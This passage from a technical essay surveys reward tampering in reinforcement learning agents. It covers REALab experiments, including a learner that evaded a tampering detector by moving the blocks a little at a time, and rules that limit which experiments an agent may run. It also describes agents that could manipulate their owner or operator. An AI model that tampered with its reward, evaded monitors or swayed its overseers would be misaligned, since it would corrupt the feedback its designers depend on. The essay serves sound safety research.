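| Standard learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard learner with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Learner with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The learner with a secure reward had no incentive to touch the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is a fair estimate of how often an agent moves them by accident. Decoupled policy gradients matched that rate. But most of the improvement over the standard learner came from short-horizon approval without decoupling. Agents trained this way collected apples and tampered only when their route took them past a block.

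In a second task, where agents collect some objects and avoid others, decoupling made no visible difference, probably because the approval scores came from an agent trained to avoid tampering. Every approval agent tampered in 1–3% of episodes, compared with 68% for the standard learner. Decoupling mattered much more in 1,000 small random worlds with strong corruption, where decoupled policy gradients earned over 80% of the approver's true return in every world, while the coupled version did so in 35% of them.

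Before training, the detector caught every episode of tampering by a separate agent. The researchers then used it to penalise a learner and to end any episode in which it detected tampering with high confidence. The learner eventually began spinning between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Random actions often shifted the base block, which corrupted the feedback for the rest of the episode. For approval agents this only added noise, because a constant shift leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. It harmed imitation agents far more, because the distance between the blocks encoded which action a demonstrator would take, so shifting the base block made the feedback indicate the wrong action. One imitation method got about half its usual return and another about a quarter, though neither gave the agent an incentive to tamper.

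### When the answer depends on the question

The guarantee for decoupled approval assumes that tampering shifts the answers to all questions equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It doesn't hold in REALab, but decoupled agents still tampered little there. The researchers suspect that the method can tolerate exceptions if the agent is unlikely to choose the actions that cause them. The assumption fails when an action raises the score for that same action more than for others. For example, a robot that persuades its owner that marks under the table don't matter will get higher approval when it asks about leaving them, but not when it asks about mopping. The assumption also fails if tampering replaces every score with the same number, because the answers then contain no information.

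The method also needs a supervisor who can judge actions that the agent doesn't take. The simulated approver could do this because it had already mastered the task. A person would have to imagine the consequences, which people find harder than waiting to see what happens. According to *MONA*, a later method that also combines approval with a short horizon, a key question is how far approval depends on the outcome the agent achieves. An overseer who predicts an action's usefulness without seeing the outcome gives the agent less to exploit. But if the agent can influence the overseer, it has an incentive to take the first step of a reward hack and steer the overseer towards completing it. Running each plan in a simulator before approving it brings back most of the incentives of ordinary reinforcement learning, although the agent can't exploit real-world flaws that the simulator leaves out.

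A chance action can cause the same problem without any nudging. Suppose the robot happens to remark that nobody ever looks under the table, and the owner comes to agree. From then on, the owner sincerely approves of leaving the marks there, even when the robot asks about it while doing something else.

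## Rules that limit which experiments an agent may run

A robot that gains nothing by tampering with its reward signal can still do so by accident. It can change its owner's mind with a chance remark, or cover its lens with a cloth before it knows what the cloth does. To prevent this, designers have to limit what the robot may try. Researchers have proposed rules that can make permission for an experiment depend on the agent's own beliefs, a mentor's habits, a person with a veto, a locked door or a second AI system. Every rule reduces how much the agent can learn, and several would still let the robot cover its lens.

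### A rule about the agent's beliefs

Metoyer's small charge for pressing the reset button worked because the designers knew which button to charge for. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose a rule that doesn't need a list of bad actions. Their agent doesn't know its true utility function, which says how much each state of the world is worth to the designers, and it treats rewards as evidence about that function. It holds two sets of beliefs:

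- B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will receive reward r in state s.
- C(r | s) is the probability that state s is truly worth r, found by adding up the probabilities of all the utility functions that give it that value.

If the sensor works, the reward equals the true value, so the two should agree. The agent may take an action only if, for every state s that it thinks the action could lead to and every reward r,

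B(r | s) = C(r | s)

Suppose the owner scores the floor by looking at the robot's camera picture. The robot assigns probability 0.9 to the owner taking off a point for each spot, and 0.1 to the owner not minding spots and always giving 0. With eight spots and a clear lens, it expects a reward of −8 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. It assigns the same probabilities to the floor's true value, so the rule is satisfied. With a cloth over the lens, the owner would see no spots and give 0 in either case. B(0 | s) is then 1 while C(0 | s) is still 0.1, so the robot is not allowed to cover the lens.

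Without the rule, the robot would treat that 0 as proof that the owner doesn't mind spots, and would value the covered lens at 0. It would value cleaning away one spot at 0.9 × (−7) = −6.3, so it would choose to cover the lens with the cloth.

Everitt and Hutter prove that a permitted action can't shift the agent's beliefs about its utility function in a direction the agent could predict. This is close to Armstrong and colleagues' "unriggable" condition, applied to one action at a time. The expected value of a permitted action then depends only on the states it leads to and on what the agent already believes about its utility function, so the agent has nothing to gain from a false reward reading.

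They checked this in a toy model with 20 states. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions: working, reversing the sign of the reward, stuck at −3, or stuck at 3. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose the sensor stuck at 3. Under most settings, the rule restricted the other agent to states with a working sensor.

Everitt and Hutter also say, in a chess example, that the rule permits tampering that fixes the sensor at 0 or reverses its sign. By their definition, the rule permits these changes only in the neutral position, where the true value is 0 and neither change affects the reading. It forbids both in the losing position, so it is stricter than the example suggests.

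### When those beliefs are wrong

The rule can't stop an effect the agent doesn't foresee. If a robot expects a cloth to leave the picture unchanged, its two sets of beliefs agree, and the rule lets it cover the lens. The robot learns from that trial, and the rule then forbids a second one. Covering the lens once does little harm, but a first trial can also have a permanent effect, as when a remark changes the owner's standard.

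The rule does better if the robot knows that a cloth blocks the picture but doesn't know how the counting program will respond. In the earlier example, such a robot gave probability 0.6 to a reading of 0 and 0.4 to a penalty of −20, and found a one-step trial worthwhile. The rule forbids that trial because those predictions don't match what the robot believes the floor is worth.

Errors about the utility function are harder to catch. If every utility function the robot considers plausible assigns high value to a spotless picture instead of a spotless floor, then a covered lens is worth 0 according to the robot's beliefs, and the rule allows the cloth. Everitt and Hutter suggest working out C from the agent's reward predictions in a few states where the designers know the sensor works. In the toy model, which had ten utility functions and seven possible rewards, two well-chosen states were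 enough. But if the lens was already fogged in one of those states, the rule would compare every later reading with a false standard.

Learned beliefs will also rarely agree exactly, so a robot that required exact agreement might be unable to act. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one action passes. Designers could allow a small mismatch, but the robot could exploit it. With a tolerance of 0.05, it could look for a camera angle that raised the chance of a 0 from 0.10 to 0.15, which would gain it 0.4 points a step when the floor has eight spots. The paper leaves open how much mismatch is safe and how to extend the rule beyond a single action.

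The rule also forbids harmless behaviour. If the robot turns its camera to the wall, the owner sees no spots and gives 0, just as with the cloth. A robot that has to move its camera to work would break the rule repeatedly. The rule suits a fixed camera that can see the whole floor.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues, who proved that agents that try everything tend to end up destroyed or incapacitated, designed Mentee to explore only through a mentor. It works as follows:

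1. Mentee keeps probabilities for how the world works and for how the mentor behaves. It updates the first after every step and the second only after steps on which the mentor acted.
2. For stretches of every length, it estimates how much it would learn about both if the mentor chose the actions.
3. It lets the mentor choose the next action with a probability that rises with those estimates.
4. Otherwise, it follows the policy with the highest expected reward by its current beliefs.

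The probability of deferring is

Σ_m Σ_k [1 / (m²(m + 1))] × min{1, (η/m) × V_m,k}

where m is the length of a stretch, k runs from 0 to m − 1, and V_m,k is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from the following m steps. The constant η sets how readily it defers. The terms with k above 0 make the mentor more likely to finish a stretch that looked informative when it began.

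The weights in the formula add up to 1, so if Mentee expects to learn the same amount v per step whatever the length of the stretch, the formula reduces to η × v, capped at 1. With η = 0.1 and v = 0.5 bits, Mentee defers about once in twenty steps.

The probability that Mentee defers to the mentor falls to zero because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty. If that probability kept returning to some fixed level, the mentor would keep taking over for periods that give Mentee new information, and the total would eventually exceed what Mentee had to learn. Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what the mentor would earn and would notice if its own policy earned less. In the limit, it therefore does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. The proof assumes that Mentee doesn't become ever more far-sighted and that its hypotheses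 include the mentor's real policy.

In the grid with permanent traps, the mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Cells that gave rewards were at least five moves from the start. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor or any of the three agents that explored for themselves. A mentor that moves mostly at random is easy to beat. The experiment shows that a little guidance from a mentor that knows the dangers can prevent irreversible mistakes, but it doesn't test tampering.

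Cohen and colleagues warn that only Mentee's exploration is safe, since Mentee may generalise badly when it acts for itself. For a reward channel, this exception is very wide, because a policy that maximises expected reward over many hypotheses will run any test expected to gain more reward than it loses. If Mentee held the beliefs that made the one-step trial with the cloth worthwhile, it would run the trial without consulting the mentor.

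### Doing only what the mentor might do

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) also restricts the agent's own actions. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the mentor behaves. It picks one at random according to its probability, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, then picks again. Before each action, the agent checks whether any hypothesis it still holds rules out the mentor taking that action in the current state. If one does, the agent lets the mentor act instead. This rule is broader than Cohen and colleagues' description of it, in which the agent takes an action only if it has seen the mentor take it from the same state.

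The agent can therefore do something it has never seen the mentor do, as long as every remaining hypothesis allows it. To avoid asking the mentor forever, it discards hypotheses that become too improbable, which risks discarding the true one.

Kosoy assumes that the mentor never does lasting damage to future reward and sometimes takes the best action. The agent's performance then approaches that of the best policy, even if the mentor is usually mediocre. Planning 10,000 times further ahead requires only about ten times as many requests for help. But the result covers only worlds with finitely many states.

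The assumption about the mentor causes trouble if the agent can tamper with its reward, because "best" means best by the reward the agent receives. If covering the lens earns the most under every hypothesis, then under every hypothesis the mentor must sometimes cover it. The robot may then cover the lens without asking, although an honest mentor never would. Kosoy's rule protects the agent from traps that lower its reward, but it can fail when a false reading raises the reward.

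*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst plausible case. The agent ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones, stopping once their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold, β. It then picks the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and cleaning earns 0.6 per step. The robot has three models of what happens if it covers the lens:

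| Probability of the model | Reward per step after covering the lens |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.16 | 0 for ever |
| 0.04 | 0.6 |

The expected reward from covering the lens with the cloth is about 0.82, so a robot that simply maximises expected reward does it. A pessimistic robot with β set to 0.95 considers the top two models, values using the cloth at 0 and keeps cleaning. If β is lowered to 0.75, it considers only the top model and covers the lens.

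This agent also has a mentor. To decide whether to defer, it samples one model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. The mentor acts if that exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every option has a worst-case value of 0. As with Mentee, deferral fades to zero and the agent performs at least as well as the mentor in the limit.

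The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For a very broad class of events, the agent's models include a twin of the real world that behaves identically until the event occurs and then gives no reward for ever. Nothing short of the event can refute the twin, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent always allows for it. The lemma about trying everything used the opposite kind of twin, in which one more attempt led to perfect reward. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

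1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is how probable the twin is relative to it. Designers don't have to define the event or even think of it. But if w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long period first, which raises the agent's confidence in the true model.

A precedent can also remove the protection. If the mentor once covers the lens to keep paint off it, the event "someone covers the lens" has happened, and its twin is refuted. The event "the robot covers the lens when nobody is painting" still has a twin, but that twin is more complicated, so it will usually have a lower prior probability and require a β even closer to 1.

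A pessimistic agent can do better than its mentor instead of just copying it. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. Computation is a larger difficulty, since nobody can run this agent with a realistic set of models. Cohen and Hutter also note that extreme worst-case planning did more harm than good in an earlier experiment.

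The 2025 result by Plaut and colleagues covers worlds with infinitely many states, where an agent may never see the same state twice. Their agent compares its current state with earlier ones and asks the mentor for help if none is similar enough. Otherwise, it relies on what it has learned from the mentor. Its average shortfall from the mentor's performance and its rate of asking both fall towards zero, even if some mistakes are permanent.

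In this model the agent learns from states and the mentor's answers, and doesn't need to receive rewards. This removes the usual reward channel, though the agent could still influence the mentor. The drawback is slow learning. If describing a state takes n numbers, the bound on total shortfall after T steps grows like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Halving the bound on the average shortfall takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about four million times as many when n is 10.

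### Vetoes and reversible actions

A person who can veto an agent's actions has to recognise harmful experiments, whereas a mentor in these designs only has to avoid carrying them out. Cohen and colleagues accept that a veto is better if the person can spot risky actions as they arise, because the agent is otherwise free to get on with its work, but they doubt that people can do this in complex environments. A mentor may never carry out a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is long and unfamiliar, and may still not see the danger when an agent begins it. For example, the robot might put a cloth on the shelf above its camera, open a window and wait for the draught to blow the cloth down. An owner who checks each action separately has no obvious reason to stop any of them.

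Mentors can fail in a related way. A mentor might ask the tired owner, out of politeness, "You don't mind if we leave those two marks, do you?" Asking this is itself the harmful experiment, and an agent that follows precedent may start asking it too.

A veto also takes a lot of attention. At one action a second, a robot takes 28,800 actions in an eight-hour day. If it deferred as often as Mentee did in the grid, the mentor would choose about 1,900 of them. If the robot learns from the vetoes, it may learn to tamper in ways the owner overlooks, as the learner in REALab did when researchers penalised it with a tampering detector.

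Another approach is to allow only actions that probably let the agent return to its current state. Cohen and colleagues list it among earlier work on safe exploration. Taken literally, this rule forbids mopping, because the robot can't put the dirt back, but permits the cloth, which can be removed. Designers would have to specify which changes need to be reversible, and for a reward channel that means deciding in advance what counts as damage.

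Even if the robot undoes a trial's physical effects, a record of the trial stays in its training data. Suppose the robot considers only the next reward, values covering the lens at −8 and cleaning at −7, and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each reward it receives. One covered step with a reward of 0 raises the estimate for covering to −7.2. A second raises it to −6.48, and the robot now prefers covering the lens to cleaning. The robot uncovers the lens after each trial, but the rewards of 0 remain in the training data. Designers could delete the readings from those steps if they knew which ones to delete. They can't require the robot's memory to be reversible as well, because then it could never learn anything.

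### A sealed room with a door

Designers can also limit how far the effects of an experiment reach before the agent has collected its reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an early version of its agent that shares a sealed room with its operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. The agent tries to maximize only the rewards from the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode and sets any remaining rewards to zero.

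The agent explores for whole episodes at a time, during which a separate human mentor chooses the actions. It is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn, and the probability of exploring also fades to zero. In all other episodes, it plans as though its single most probable model of the world were certainly true. Unlike Mentee, it therefore has no reason to test one model against another.

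The remaining risk comes from an ambiguity like that over whether reward comes from the box or the camera. The agent might suppose that its reward is the number the computer ends up storing rather than the number the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later alters the computer's memory.

Cohen and colleagues respond by penalising models according to how much memory they use during an episode. A model in which outside events affect the present reward must track the outside world as well as the room. They prove that, with a severe enough penalty, the agent will probably settle on a harmless model eventually, if accurate but harmful models always use more memory than the true one. Their evidence for this assumption is indirect. Among successful agents on a public leaderboard, those that worked in larger environments used more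 memory. The guarantee also does not cover how the agent behaves before it settles.

Few experiments are off limits inside the room. The agent can try out arguments on the operator and learn which ones earn high rewards. Cohen and colleagues accept that it has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. They regard this as a fault that people can fix by trial and error, since its effects on reward stay in the room. That seems reasonable for a wrong answer to a technical question, but less so for a change in the operator's opinions, because the operator carries those out of the room. The rule also severely limits a cleaning robot, which could clean only the room it was locked in.

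### Separating prediction from action

Bengio and colleagues propose separating the system that models how the world behaves from any agent that acts in it. Their Scientist AI would generate theories to explain data, give each a probability, and use them to estimate how likely any proposed answer is. It would keep no memory between questions and receive no reward from the world.

In the plan, a separate generator proposes experiments, favouring those that would most reduce uncertainty about the theories. It can learn to do this without running real experiments, by drawing a theory from the system's current beliefs, simulating what an experiment would show if the theory were true, and estimating how informative the result would be. A copy of the Scientist AI acts as a guardrail. It estimates the chance that a proposed experiment would violate any plausible reading of the safety rules, and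 blocks the experiment if that chance is too high. People carry out the experiments that pass and add the results to the data.

The generator would still propose covering the camera. Suppose the system is unsure whether an agent's reward follows the box or the camera, and gives the camera a probability of 0.1. Holding a false number in front of the camera would settle the question and yield about 0.47 bits of information. Another day of ordinary work would yield none, so a good generator would rank the false-number test first. But neither the generator nor the predictor is rewarded for leaving the number there.

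Bengio and colleagues recognise that a system designing experiments to gain information might tamper with the sources of that information. They suggest excluding experiments that do this and having the system treat its own computations as outside the world it is reasoning about. The designers still have to define what counts as tampering, as they do for an ordinary reward channel.

The Scientist AI is a research plan from 2025, and it depends heavily on people. Experiments can go only as fast as people can run them, and someone who repeatedly asked the predictor what an agent would do next, then did it, would have rebuilt the agent. Some jobs, such as mopping an office, also need a system that can act. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail that can veto such agents' actions. It wouldn't get tired like the owner, but they say it must be at least as capable as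 the agent it checks.

### The four experiments under each rule

Suppose the mentor is an experienced cleaner who mops, turns the camera while working, and never covers the lens or questions the owner in the evening. The owner holds the veto. The robot knows that a cloth blocks the picture. The table shows whether the robot may run each experiment:

| Rule | What decides | Mop a patch | Turn the camera to the wall | Cover the lens for one step | Ask the tired owner if the floor is clean |
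|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief consistency | The robot's two sets of beliefs | Yes | No, if this hides spots | No | No, if it expects a biased answer |
| Mentee | Information gain, then expected reward | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the test looks profitable | Yes, if the question looks profitable |
| Kosoy's agent | Whether the mentor might do it | Yes | Yes | No, unless every hypothesis calls it the best action | No, with the same exception |
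| Pessimistic agent, β near 1 | The worst plausible model | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| Plaut and colleagues' agent | Similarity to earlier states | Yes | Yes | Unlikely in a familiar room | The mentor decides if evenings are unfamiliar |
| Reversible actions only | Whether the robot can undo it | No, read literally | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it expects no lasting effect |
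| Human veto | The owner | Yes | Yes | No, if the owner sees the danger | Probably, since the owner is tired |
| Sealed room | The door | Yes, inside | Yes, inside | Yes, inside | Yes, inside |
| Scientist AI | The guardrail, then the people who run the experiment | If they approve | If they approve | If they approve | If they approve |

The pessimistic agent comes closest to what the designers want, but it is among the hardest to build. Vetoing experiments and confining the agent are much easier, but both can still allow an experiment that changes what the reward signal measures.

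### Tests that would reveal a broken sensor

A ban on altering the robot's view also rules out a standard way to check its camera. Suppose the lens slowly fogs over until the counting program misses two of every eight spots. The reward rises from −8 to −6, as though the floor had become cleaner. A technician could find the fault in a minute by holding up a card with eight printed dots and checking whether the program counts eight. The ban covers this test because it is physically the same act as taping a false picture to the lens.

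The belief-consistency rule would stop the robot from using the card to check whether its lens needed wiping, because the reading would depend on the card and not the floor. If the robot began to suspect that the lens was fogged, its reward predictions would stop matching its beliefs about what the floor was worth, and the rule might then block every ordinary action. The robot could still wipe the lens, because its predictions and beliefs would match again afterwards.

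If the mentor uses the card while the robot is learning, Mentee gets strong evidence that its reward follows the camera, without having to run the test itself. For the pessimistic agent, the mentor's use of the card sets a precedent. The check is safer if a technician does it while the robot's learning is switched off and keeps the readings out of its training data. If the lens can fail on any day, a weekly check leaves a fault in place for half a week on average.

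A technician can check only for faults that somebody has thought of. The NetHack agent exposed a flaw in its scoring program because it explored more widely than earlier agents had. Designers could get some of the same benefit by letting a second robot experiment freely on a copy of the reward channel in a closed test room. They would pass its discoveries to the engineers but not to the robot that cleans the office.
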